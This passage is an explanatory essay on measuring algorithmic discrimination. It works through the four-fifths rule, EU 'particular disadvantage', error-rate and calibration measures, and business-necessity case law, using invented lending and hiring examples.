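Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The statistic z is the gap between the two rates, measured in standard deviations. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation.

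| | One group selected | Other group selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Large employer | 25,000 of 50,000 (50%) | 24,000 of 50,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Invented lender | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.50 | 18.3 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in three. Selecting one more person from the less successful group would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. The large employer passes the rule comfortably, but chance does not plausibly explain its gap.

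Statistical significance doesn't show whether a two-point gap matters. At equal rates, 1,000 more people would have got jobs, but each applicant's chance was only two percentage points lower. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, compare this to medicine, where a large trial can detect a real effect that is too small to help any patient. The same problem arises on any platform with millions of users, because almost every difference between groups will be statistically significant.

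In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a hair test for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white officers' tests. Since nearly everyone passed, the impact ratio was about 0.99. A federal appeals court still held that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. It declined to require practical significance as well, partly because it saw no workable definition of the term.

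Watkins and colleagues note that the two significance tests courts see most often, the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, occasionally conflict. If an employer hires 9 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is about 4% under the chi-squared test and about 8% under Fisher's test. With the usual 5% limit, the gap is significant under the chi-squared test but not under Fisher's.

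### How a screening device became a definition

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a definition that many machine-learning researchers have since used. It treats a dataset as having "disparate impact" if

P(Ŷ = 1 | minority) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues describe how the definition researchers use departs from the four-fifths rule. It omits the enforcement agencies, the employment setting and the exceptions. It also compares only two groups and divides by the majority's rate, whereas the Guidelines divide by the highest rate, which may belong to a minority. Suppose an employer selects 60% of the majority group, 80% of one minority and 50% of another. Under the researchers' definition, the ratio for the less successful minority is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Under the Guidelines, it is 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63, and the majority group's ratio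 is also below the threshold, at 0.75.

Treating the ratio as decisive is a more serious mistake. Because an employer can still justify a gap, a company with a ratio of 0.6 may win and one with a ratio of 0.9 may lose. An engineer therefore can't make a model lawful just by adjusting it until its ratio reaches 0.81.

Popular fairness software now includes the measure, so an engineer can compute "disparate impact" without reading any law. The confusion persists in recent work. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the US. The paper also reports that correcting the decisions its audit flags does not raise the ratio to "legal parity", which is not a standard in US law. Chien and colleagues criticise overemphasis on the rule and cite the EEOC's description of it as "merely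 a rule of thumb". But they also say that *Griggs* endorsed the rule, though the Supreme Court decided *Griggs* seven years before the Guidelines appeared.

Watkins and colleagues go too far in calling the four-fifths rule irrelevant to a finding of disparate impact. The rule can be evidence of a gap, though it cannot decide the case. Courts cite it, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the trial judge implicitly relied on it to find that an exam had unequal effects.

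### Particular disadvantage in the EU and the UK

EU and UK law set no threshold like the 0.8 figure and require only a "particular disadvantage". Grazioso and colleagues point out that nobody needs to have suffered harm yet, because the definition covers what a practice "would" do. A company can therefore assess a model against the same test before launching it.

Wachter and colleagues looked for a threshold in the case law of the Court of Justice and national courts. They found that judges weighed the kind of harm, how badly it affected each person and how many people it affected. A minor harm was sometimes sufficient if it affected enough people. The Court of Justice mostly used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" instead of figures. When it did cite figures, it accepted that rules disadvantaging part-time workers could discriminate against women where women made up 80%,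 87% or 87.9% of those workers. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be too low.

Those percentages describe who makes up the disadvantaged group rather than how each group fares. Group B made up 75% of the invented lender's refusals, slightly less than the share in any of those cases. If only 100 people from B had applied and the lender had again approved 40% of them, B would account for 60 of 260 refusals, or 23%. The approval rate for B would be the same, but the disadvantage would look far smaller.

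Wachter and colleagues call the courts' approach "negative dominance" because courts check whether the protected group forms a majority of the people who lose out. Early European cases mostly concerned sex, and the approach works tolerably well for women, who make up about half the population, but badly for minorities. A ban on beards at work would exclude observant Sikh men, but Sikhs would make up only about 2% of those excluded because so few bearded men in Britain are Sikh.

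In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. It recommended comparing the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. When the rule took effect in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court thought the gap too small on its face, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords found by a majority that this one had persisted and was large enough, though it held that the government could justify the rule.

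Judges have not followed this method consistently. In *Bilka* (1986), a department store excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The store argued that women received 81.3% of the pensions while making up 72% of the staff. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court considered only the workers who were excluded.

Claimants can also win without statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a German rule gave priority to applicants who had done compulsory military service. Only men had to serve, so the Court of Justice did not need statistics to find that the rule disadvantaged women. Judges have been wary of requiring statistics, partly because a "battle of numbers" favours whichever side can produce more convincing figures. Common sense is less helpful with a model that uses hundreds of inputs, because nobody can tell from looking at them which group will be disadvantaged.

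### Why Wachter and colleagues think fairness cannot be automated

To decide whether a gap is unlawful, a program would have to determine whom the challenged rule affects, which groups to compare, how much harm is too much and which evidence to accept. European courts settle these points case by case, in light of local history and politics. Wachter and colleagues call this flexibility "contextual equality" and regard it as deliberate and valuable. They argue that only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make such choices. A developer who writes a threshold into code makes the choice for everyone the system affects, and may pick whichever measure makes the system look best.

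The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it shows only that software cannot make a court's decision. A company still needs some internal limit that triggers a review. Wachter and colleagues largely accept this, since they want systems to produce standard statistics automatically, as an early warning for the company and as evidence for a judge.

Their defence of flexibility also has limits. Examining only the losers in one case and only the winners in another looks more like inconsistency than sensitivity to context. They themselves urge judges to abandon negative dominance and compare both groups in every case.

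### Conditional demographic disparity

The statistic they recommend is conditional demographic disparity, which Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders had proposed under another name in 2013. An analyst divides applicants into sets of people who share some legitimate attribute R, such as the same qualification. Within each set, the analyst compares the protected group's share of the rejected applicants, D, with its share of the accepted ones, A. There is a disparity if

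D_R > A_R

Without any condition, these shares are 75% and 33% for group B in the lending example.

Wachter and colleagues use graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which statisticians studied in 1975, to show how a condition, in this case department, can change the measured gap between groups. Berkeley had accepted 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In a published subset of six departments, women made up 32% of the admitted applicants and 46% of the rejected ones. After adjustment for department, they made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, which slightly favored women.

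The adjusted figures are averages across departments, weighted by the number of applicants to each, which guards against a false alarm from one small department. Wachter and colleagues would report these shares without setting a threshold and let a judge decide whether the difference is acceptable.

### How the choice of pool changes the answer

The same reversal can occur within one company. Suppose an employer fills sales jobs and design jobs in the same month:

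| | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Design | 16 of 160 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 36 of 200 (18%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

An auditor can correctly calculate perfect demographic parity within each job and, after combining the jobs, an impact ratio of 0.43 with a z of about 5.2.

If women freely chose to apply for the more competitive job, the separate figures are the better guide to how the employer assessed them. If the employer's website steered women towards design and men towards sales, relying on the separate figures would hide the practice that kept women out. The table cannot show which happened.

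Real cases have depended on the same kind of choice. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a district in the suburbs of St Louis that had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the wider area if the city was included and 5.7% if it was not. Hiring at the 15.4% rate would have meant about 62 Black hires, more than six standard deviations above the actual number, while hiring at the 5.7% rate would have meant about 23, less than two standard deviations above it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which labour market was relevant.

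### Who decides what to hold constant

In Europe, the pool depends largely on whom the challenged rule covers. Wachter and colleagues report that the Court of Justice refused to rely on figures for Berlin when the rule applied throughout Germany, but accepted figures for Bavarian civil servants when the rule applied only to them. The pool is harder to define for a model that ranks applicants for an international company. It might be everyone who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only those with the minimum qualifications.

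The prison service in Mr Naeem's case wanted to compare only chaplains who had joined since 2002, when it began to employ salaried Muslim chaplains. That would have excluded most of the long-serving Christian chaplains and so eliminated the disadvantage. Lady Hale rejected the narrower pool because the pay scale applied to every chaplain. In her view, the rule the claimant identifies normally determines the pool.

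Parties in American cases also dispute which pool of people to compare and which variables to hold constant. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a statistical analysis of salaries could be good evidence of discrimination even though it omitted some factors that might affect pay. The employer had pointed to missing factors without showing that including them would remove the gap.

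In research, by contrast, the analyst chooses which variables to hold constant. Grazioso and colleagues call this a normative decision and compare it to the legal question of justification, because holding a variable constant treats it as an acceptable reason for different results. If the variable is a proxy for the protected characteristic, adjusting for it can hide the disparity that the adjustment was supposed to explain.

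In the lending example, the lender uses its own credit score to approve every high scorer and refuse every low scorer in both groups, so the disparity disappears when it compares only applicants with the same score. Any lender that applies one cut-off to everybody could clear itself this way, however biased the score. In court, the score would be the practice under challenge, and the lender would have to justify it before using it to explain the gap.

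Conditional demographic disparity is therefore useful only once somebody has justified the choice of variables it conditions on. An auditor could report the gap with and without each variable, so that a judge can see which one reduces it. For the employer above, that would mean publishing all three rows of the table and explaining how applicants came to apply for each job.

### Fair totals and unfair stages

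An employer can also divide its figures by stage. Connecticut considered candidates for promotion to welfare supervisor only if they passed a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who failed sued. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates who had passed, or 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white candidates.

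The state argued that this "bottom line" defeated the claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding someone with an unjustified exam. Connecticut therefore still had to show that the exam was job-related.

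Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should look at how the group fares in the whole process. He feared that employers with little money to validate their tests would turn to quotas. A claimant does need group statistics to show that the exam has unequal effects, but the majority did not let the employer use the group's overall success to answer an individual's complaint.

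Under *Teal*, a company that audits only its final decisions can miss a legally relevant disparity at an earlier stage. Suppose a CV-screening model passes 100 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women, and interviewers then hire 20 people of each sex. The company hires 10% of both groups and satisfies demographic parity, but the screen has an impact ratio of 0.5. A woman whom the model rejected could challenge the screen, and the company would have to justify it. European claimants can similarly focus on a single stage, because they choose which rule to challenge.

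Powell also noticed a way around the ruling. An employer could stop using the exam as a barrier and combine its results with other factors in a single decision, leaving only the final hiring figures to compare. Many hiring models already merge test results, experience and other inputs into one score. A claimant who has to challenge such a model as a whole could not show a gap if the groups' overall hiring rates were equal.

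## Error rates and calibration: technical measures without a settled legal counterpart

A selection rate is the same whether the people refused loans would have repaid them or defaulted. The lender in the example refused 600 people in group B, and the 240 who would have repaid have a stronger complaint than the 360 who would have defaulted. Researchers therefore also compare how often a model is right or wrong about people in each group. They mostly use four measures, none of which has an established place in discrimination law.

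### The four measures

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay the loan, and Y = 0 means the applicant would default. Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. G is the applicant's group, and S is the score.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate for everyone who would repay:

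P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The lender approves 720 of the 800 repayers in group A (90%) and 360 of the 600 in group B (60%), so it fails by 30 percentage points. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Here the rates are 80 of 200 (40%) and 40 of 400 (10%). Members of A have a better chance of a loan whether or not they would repay it.

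Predictive parity starts from the people the lender approved and requires the same share of them to repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In both groups 90% of approved applicants repay, so the lender passes. It also satisfies calibration, which requires every score s to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A high score means a 90% chance of repayment and a low score a 40% chance, whichever group the applicant belongs to.

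Calibration and predictive parity coincide here because the score has only two values. With more values, a score can satisfy one without the other, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out. Another lender might approve 400 people from each of two groups, all with scores of 95% or 80%. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, but 300 of the first group have the higher score and only 100 of the second do. About 91% of the first group's borrowers will repay, compared with 84% of the second's, so the lender fails predictive parity.

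### Why the measures conflict

The invented lender could tell a regulator that its approved borrowers repay equally often in both groups. A member of B could reply that the lender refuses 40% of creditworthy people in B but only 10% in A. Both statements are true, and elementary algebra connects them. Let p be a group's base rate of repayment, TPR the share of its repayers whom the lender approves, FPR the share of its defaulters whom the lender approves, and PPV the share of its approved applicants who repay.

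1. Approved repayers make up p × TPR of the group.
2. Approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group.
3. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. It is also the second quantity divided by the first, so (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] ÷ [p × TPR].
4. Solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A, this is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4. For group B, it is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1. Both match the counts.

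Suppose the lender found a better score for group B and approved 90% of that group's repayers, while 90% of the group's approved borrowers still repaid. The formula gives an FPR of 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 15%, compared with 40% in group A. The lender would satisfy predictive parity and equal opportunity but not equalised odds. As long as the base rates differ, two groups with the same PPV and TPR will have different FPRs.

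Chouldechova used this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supported both claims. Over two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates. If COMPAS had also flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, it would have wrongly flagged Black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white defendants.

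(The vocabulary can mislead anyone who moves between these cases. A "false positive" in the COMPAS debate is a harmless person rated dangerous. In lending it is a loan to somebody who defaults, and the error that hurts a creditworthy applicant is the false negative.)

Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ between groups, a decision rule with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates. The formula allows an exception when no approved borrower defaults, because PPV is then 1 and FPR is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Few lenders could be that selective and stay in business. The result is also less restrictive than the phrase "impossibility of fairness" suggests, since the lender with the better score satisfied two of the measures at once.

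Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They combined calibration with the conditions that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. The lending example meets neither condition, because repayers average 85% in A and 70% in B, and defaulters average 60% in A and 45% in B.

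Calibration explains why these averages differ. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who will actually repay. Any points that repayers fall short of 100% must therefore turn up as points that defaulters hold above zero. With x as the average score of repayers and y as that of defaulters,

p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

In group A both sides equal 0.12, and in group B both equal 0.18. If the two groups had the same x and the same y, they would also need the same p (equal base rates), unless x were 1 and y were 0 (perfect prediction). These are the theorem's two exceptions. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it, and the easy way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires coming close to one of the exceptions.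 The theorem applies equally to a loan officer who estimates the chances by hand.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

A newer result concerns demographic parity. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, begin with the fact that a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

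(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

This gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, which is no better than choosing borrowers at random. If the lender chose at random from the 2,000 applicants in the example, 70% of its borrowers would repay. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $300, the lender would lose an average of $20 per loan.

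The paper illustrates the conflict with an invented bank that shortlists 30% of younger workers and 30% of more experienced workers for mortgages. Only 10% of the younger applicants would repay on time, compared with a third of the more experienced applicants. In each group, the bank shortlists 70% of those who would repay on time. But it also shortlists 26% of the younger applicants who would not, compared with 10% of the more experienced applicants who would not. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would see no disparity.

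The conflict described by the theorem is less severe in practice because the law rarely requires exact equality. If the lender in the running example gave group B the same TPR and FPR as group A, it would approve 80% of A and 70% of B, an impact ratio of 0.875, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

In its framework for judging whether risk profiling discriminates, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends demographic parity and does not explicitly mention error rates. This worries Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. They want investigators to check whether base rates differ between groups before drawing conclusions from selection rates alone.

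### What a court could do with an error rate

A Dutch case comes close to treating unequal errors as discrimination. In 2022 a student complained that her university's exam software, which checked for a face on camera to prevent fraud, often failed to recognise hers, apparently because of her dark skin. According to Weerts and colleagues, the Institute for Human Rights held in an interim judgment that her experience, together with research on the uneven performance of face recognition, was enough to presume indirect race discrimination, so the university had to show that it had not broken the law.

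The case is only partly a precedent for equal opportunity. Every honest student deserves to pass a face check, so their wrongful failure rate equals their overall failure rate, and the Institute did not have to separate deserving candidates from undeserving ones. A court that compared loan approvals among people who repay would have to make that separation, and would first have to accept repayment as a good reason for treating people differently.

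A lender might gladly accept that premise, since it cares about repayment. But the comparison counts against the lender, because 90% of creditworthy applicants in A get loans and only 60% in B do. It would prefer to cite predictive parity or calibration, as Northpointe did, to show that its score is equally reliable for both groups. A judge could admit both sets of figures as evidence, but the statutes do not rank one above the other. Weerts and colleagues conclude that no single metric or threshold can stand for compliance with EU law, because each contains an assumption about which differences between people justify different treatment. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that the many frameworks for governing AI also give little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness.

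### Measures that take the past as given

Some European scholars do rank the measures. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its labels without error would always satisfy it, because such a measure treats any inequality in the labels as correct. Equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration are all bias preserving. Demographic parity is not, since even a perfect predictor of repayment would violate it in this example. The paper calls measures of this second kind "bias transforming", because whoever uses them has to decide which differences between groups may remain. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, it counts 13 as bias preserving, though two of those qualify only if the model can predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic.

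Equalised odds is a form of conditional demographic parity in which the condition is the label. Using it means accepting the label as a legitimate reason for unequal results, like any other variable an analyst holds constant, but this choice is easier to overlook because it is built into the formula.

Wachter and colleagues read EU discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means removing inherited disadvantages as well as treating people alike. A model that reproduces past decisions will carry those disadvantages forward. They argue that a claimant could therefore raise a presumption of discrimination by showing that serious inequality has long existed in the field, and the company would have to justify its approach. Its defence might well fail, because it must show that a less harmful alternative would not do, and a bias transforming measure could be one.

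A claimant has to challenge the practice that causes the disadvantage. The model and its cut-off cause the refusals, whichever measure the developers used to test them. If a bank approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, that gap raises a presumption of discrimination, whether or not the developers considered equalised odds. Evidence that other companies treated the group badly in the past may explain the gap, but the claimant still has to show that the gap exists.

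EU law is also somewhat unsettled on how to treat a practice that merely reflects existing inequality. In *YS v NK* (2020), a man challenged cuts to certain large pensions, which affected mostly men. Advocate General Kokott thought that any such effect reflected men's higher earnings. Since the cuts did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes, she would have required less to justify them. A lender could argue by analogy that an accurate score only reflects inequality that others created. But the cuts in that case disadvantaged the better-off group, and members of a poorer group could answer that being refused credit makes them even poorer.

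Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred measures can also do harm. Under strict demographic parity, lenders could give loans to people who are unable to repay them because their wages are low, perhaps as a result of discrimination, and more of these borrowers could go bankrupt. They also accept bias preserving measures for testing a system, rather than for making decisions with it. For developers, the most useful part of the paper is probably the instruction to decide whether the labels can be trusted before choosing any measure that relies on them.

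### Error rates as grounds for suspicion

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates for a different reason. She argues that predictive parity and error rates are relevant to different questions, so they are not really rival definitions of fairness. Predictive parity is about belief. If a high score meant a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 70% in another, a lender would not know what to believe about an applicant with that score. Fairness, in her view, is usually about how people are treated, and for that she prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups.

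In the lending example, the lender wrongly approves 80 people in group A and wrongly refuses 80. In group B, it wrongly approves 40 and wrongly refuses 240. When the lender makes a mistake about someone in group A, that person is as likely to get a loan as to be refused one. In group B, they are six times as likely to be refused.

Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. Used this way, the difference resembles the statistics a claimant uses to open a case.

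Her separation of belief from action is harder to accept, because lenders act on what they believe. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if high scorers in group B were worse risks than high scorers in group A, the lender would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. Predictive parity removes that reason, so it has some bearing on treatment.

### One cut-off, different error rates

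A difference in error rates may also say less about a lender than Hellman hopes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is the ordinary result of applying one standard to groups whose risks differ. The lending example is a case in point. If h is the share of a group with a high score, then

TPR = 0.9h ÷ [0.9h + 0.4(1 − h)]

The result is 90% for group A, where h is 80%, and 60% for group B, where h is 40%. The lender treats everyone with the same score alike, and the difference comes entirely from how scores are distributed within each group.

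To find out whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard, an investigator would look at applicants near the cut-off, where a stricter standard for one group would show. Error rates average over all applicants, including those so far above or below the cut-off that no plausible standard would change their result. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Corbett-Davies and Goel support the argument with the Broward County data, in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Their model ranked defendants about equally well within each group. Given one defendant who was later rearrested and one who wasn't, it gave the first a higher risk 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. It still had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The researchers then made its predictions for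 Black defendants steadily worse, by averaging high and low risks together, until the false positive rates were equal. By then, the model ranked Black defendants correctly only 57% of the time, little better than chance. The Black defendants it would have detained were no longer the most dangerous, and were mostly selected by luck.

The false positive rate can improve even when a group's situation gets worse. If police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences and judges released them before trial, the rate for Black defendants would fall without helping anyone the model had wrongly flagged, because the calculation would include more harmless people.

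This is a strong objection to making equal error rates a goal. It is a weaker objection to treating unequal error rates as a warning, because it does not explain why a group's scores are low. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves show how calibration can hide discrimination. Suppose everyone in group A lives in one neighbourhood and everyone in group B in another, and a lender stops using its accurate scores and judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Each applicant's score would then be their group's average repayment rate, so the scores would be calibrated. Yet if the approval cutoff fell between the two rates, the lender would approve everyone in A and no one in B. Comparing error rates would reveal the problem, because the lender would approve every applicant in A who would repay and reject every such applicant in B.

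The two cases differ in whether the lender used the information it had. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore want lenders to make the most accurate estimates they can and apply one cut-off to everybody. (Equalising error rates usually means giving each group its own cut-off, which creates its own legal problems.) They also say that such a rule causes no unjustified disparate impact, using "unjustified" in an economist's sense. A court applying Title VII would still ask whether another practice could serve the employer as well with less effect on the group.

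### When the label is biased

Every calculation so far has assumed that the lender knows who would repay. Employers rarely have such a definite measure of who does a job well. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of each do the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 60 capable men, only 40 of the 60 capable women, and nobody else. A model learns to reproduce these ratings perfectly and recommends whoever the managers would have rated well.

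| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with good ratings | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Of those who do the job well | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Of everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

An auditor can see only the ratings, so the model scores perfectly on all four measures even though it misses a third of the capable women and none of the capable men. Of the usual statistics, only demographic parity shows a gap, because it doesn't use the ratings. The ratings also create a false difference in base rates, 60% for men and 40% for women, when the true rates are equal. Someone who cited the impossibility theorems to excuse this company's results would be relying on a difference that its own managers produced.

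Corbett-Davies and Goel distinguish errors in the label from errors in the inputs. If managers recorded women's sales figures inaccurately but the company had a sound measure of performance to use as the label, a model that took sex into account could learn to give those figures less weight. If the measure of performance is wrong, the model has nothing to correct it against, and more data of the same kind would not help. They call label error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

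A more objective label may still be biased. Wachter and colleagues give the example of passing a probation period, which seems more objective than a manager's opinion, but people also fail probation because colleagues make their working lives miserable. Criminologists often predict arrests for violence instead of all arrests, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report, whereas drug arrests fall more heavily on Black and Hispanic offenders. Repayment is one of the better labels, since a missed payment is what a lender wants to avoid. But a lender that charges one group higher interest may cause some of the defaults it records.

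Biased labels also weaken the most natural defence of a model, that it is accurate. Weerts and colleagues point out that accuracy on past data shows only that the model's predictions match the labels. For the company above, that means they match the managers' judgments. The question of justification includes whether the company should have predicted something else.

### When the label is missing

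A real lender never learns which of the 800 people it refused would have repaid. It can still calculate predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants, but not its approval rate among applicants who would repay. If none of the 600 people it refused in group B would have repaid, that rate is 100% for B. If all of them would have repaid, it is 37.5% (360 of 960). For group A, the range is 78% to 100%. The lender's records are therefore consistent with perfect equal opportunity, with a gap of more than 60 points against B, and with a smaller gap against A. The lender also cannot confirm that a low score means a 40% chance of repayment in both groups, because it lends to nobody with a low score.

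The available data therefore favour the lender, because the only measure it can compute in full from repayment records is one it passes. Selection rates require no repayment records, so claimants have a practical reason to rely on them, whatever the merits of demographic parity as an ideal.

The most direct way to fill the gap is to approve some applicants at random. If the lender made loans to 100 low scorers from each group, it could estimate each group's repayment rate to within about 10 percentage points. At an average loss of $140 per loan, the experiment would cost $28,000. About 120 of the 200 borrowers would default, which could damage their credit records. Wachter and colleagues think it highly unlikely that banks would do this regularly just to check their fairness.

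A cheaper method uses the inconsistency of human decisions. If loan applications reach officers more or less at random, the more lenient officers will have approved some people whom their colleagues would have refused, and those loans show how such applicants repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research that estimates unobserved outcomes in this way. The method works less well once a lender has replaced its officers with a model that applies a single cut-off, because nobody below the cut-off then gets a loan. A lender that wants to use this evidence has to collect it before automating, and the results will become less reliable as the mix of applicants changes.

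## Justification: when a practice with unequal effects is still lawful

A lender that approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B may be acting lawfully if it has a good enough reason. The fairness measures described so far don't include that reason. A court would ask what the lender needs the score for and how well the score serves that need. American courts developed their version of this test mainly in hiring cases.

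### Business necessity from *Albemarle* to the 1991 Act

The Albemarle Paper Company ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where applicants for skilled jobs had to pass two general ability tests. Black workers sued. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were related to the work. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which managers carried out without him. Supervisors compared 105 employees, four of them Black, with their co-workers and picked whoever did "a better job". The psychologist then found that the preferred employees had higher test scores in some groups of jobs but not in others.

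In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found the company's study inadequate to justify its employment tests. The study compared test scores with supervisors' judgments of which workers did a better job, but nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used or whether they had all used the same ones. It also covered mostly white, experienced workers near the top of the career ladder, while the company gave the tests to young newcomers, many of them Black. A team that trains a hiring model on managers' ratings of current staff repeats much of this design with more data.

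Two years later, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* concerned a rule requiring Alabama prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state said guards had to be strong, but offered no evidence connecting height and weight with the strength the job required. The Court pointed out that the state could test strength directly.

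In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court relaxed the standard, requiring only that a practice serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 restored the older concepts of job-relatedness and business necessity but did not define them. It referred courts to the decisions before *Wards Cove*, which had worded the test in several ways, so judges still disagree about how strict it is.

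A federal appeals court gave one of the strictest readings of the justification requirement in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, a test that far more women than men failed. The court held that a cut-off must reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully. The authority won in 2002 with evidence that people who passed the run met its job standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, a practice would need only to be rational or helpful, which is a much lower standard.

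### Three ways to validate a hiring test

Suppose a company uses an online test to hire call-centre staff, and Black applicants fail it more often than white applicants. The Uniform Guidelines describe three kinds of study that could show the test is job-related.

In a criterion study, the company checks whether people with higher test scores later perform better on a measure such as problems solved per hour. In a content study, it shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, for instance by having applicants deal with recorded complaints. A construct study is for tests of an underlying trait. If the test is supposed to measure patience, the company must show that it does and that patience matters in the job. The Guidelines do not let an employer validate a test of intelligence or personality with a content study alone, which rules out the easiest kind of study for many automated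 personality assessments.

A criterion study normally has to find a statistically significant correlation, r, between scores and performance. The square of r is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for. At the usual 5% level, r is significant once it exceeds roughly

2 ÷ √n

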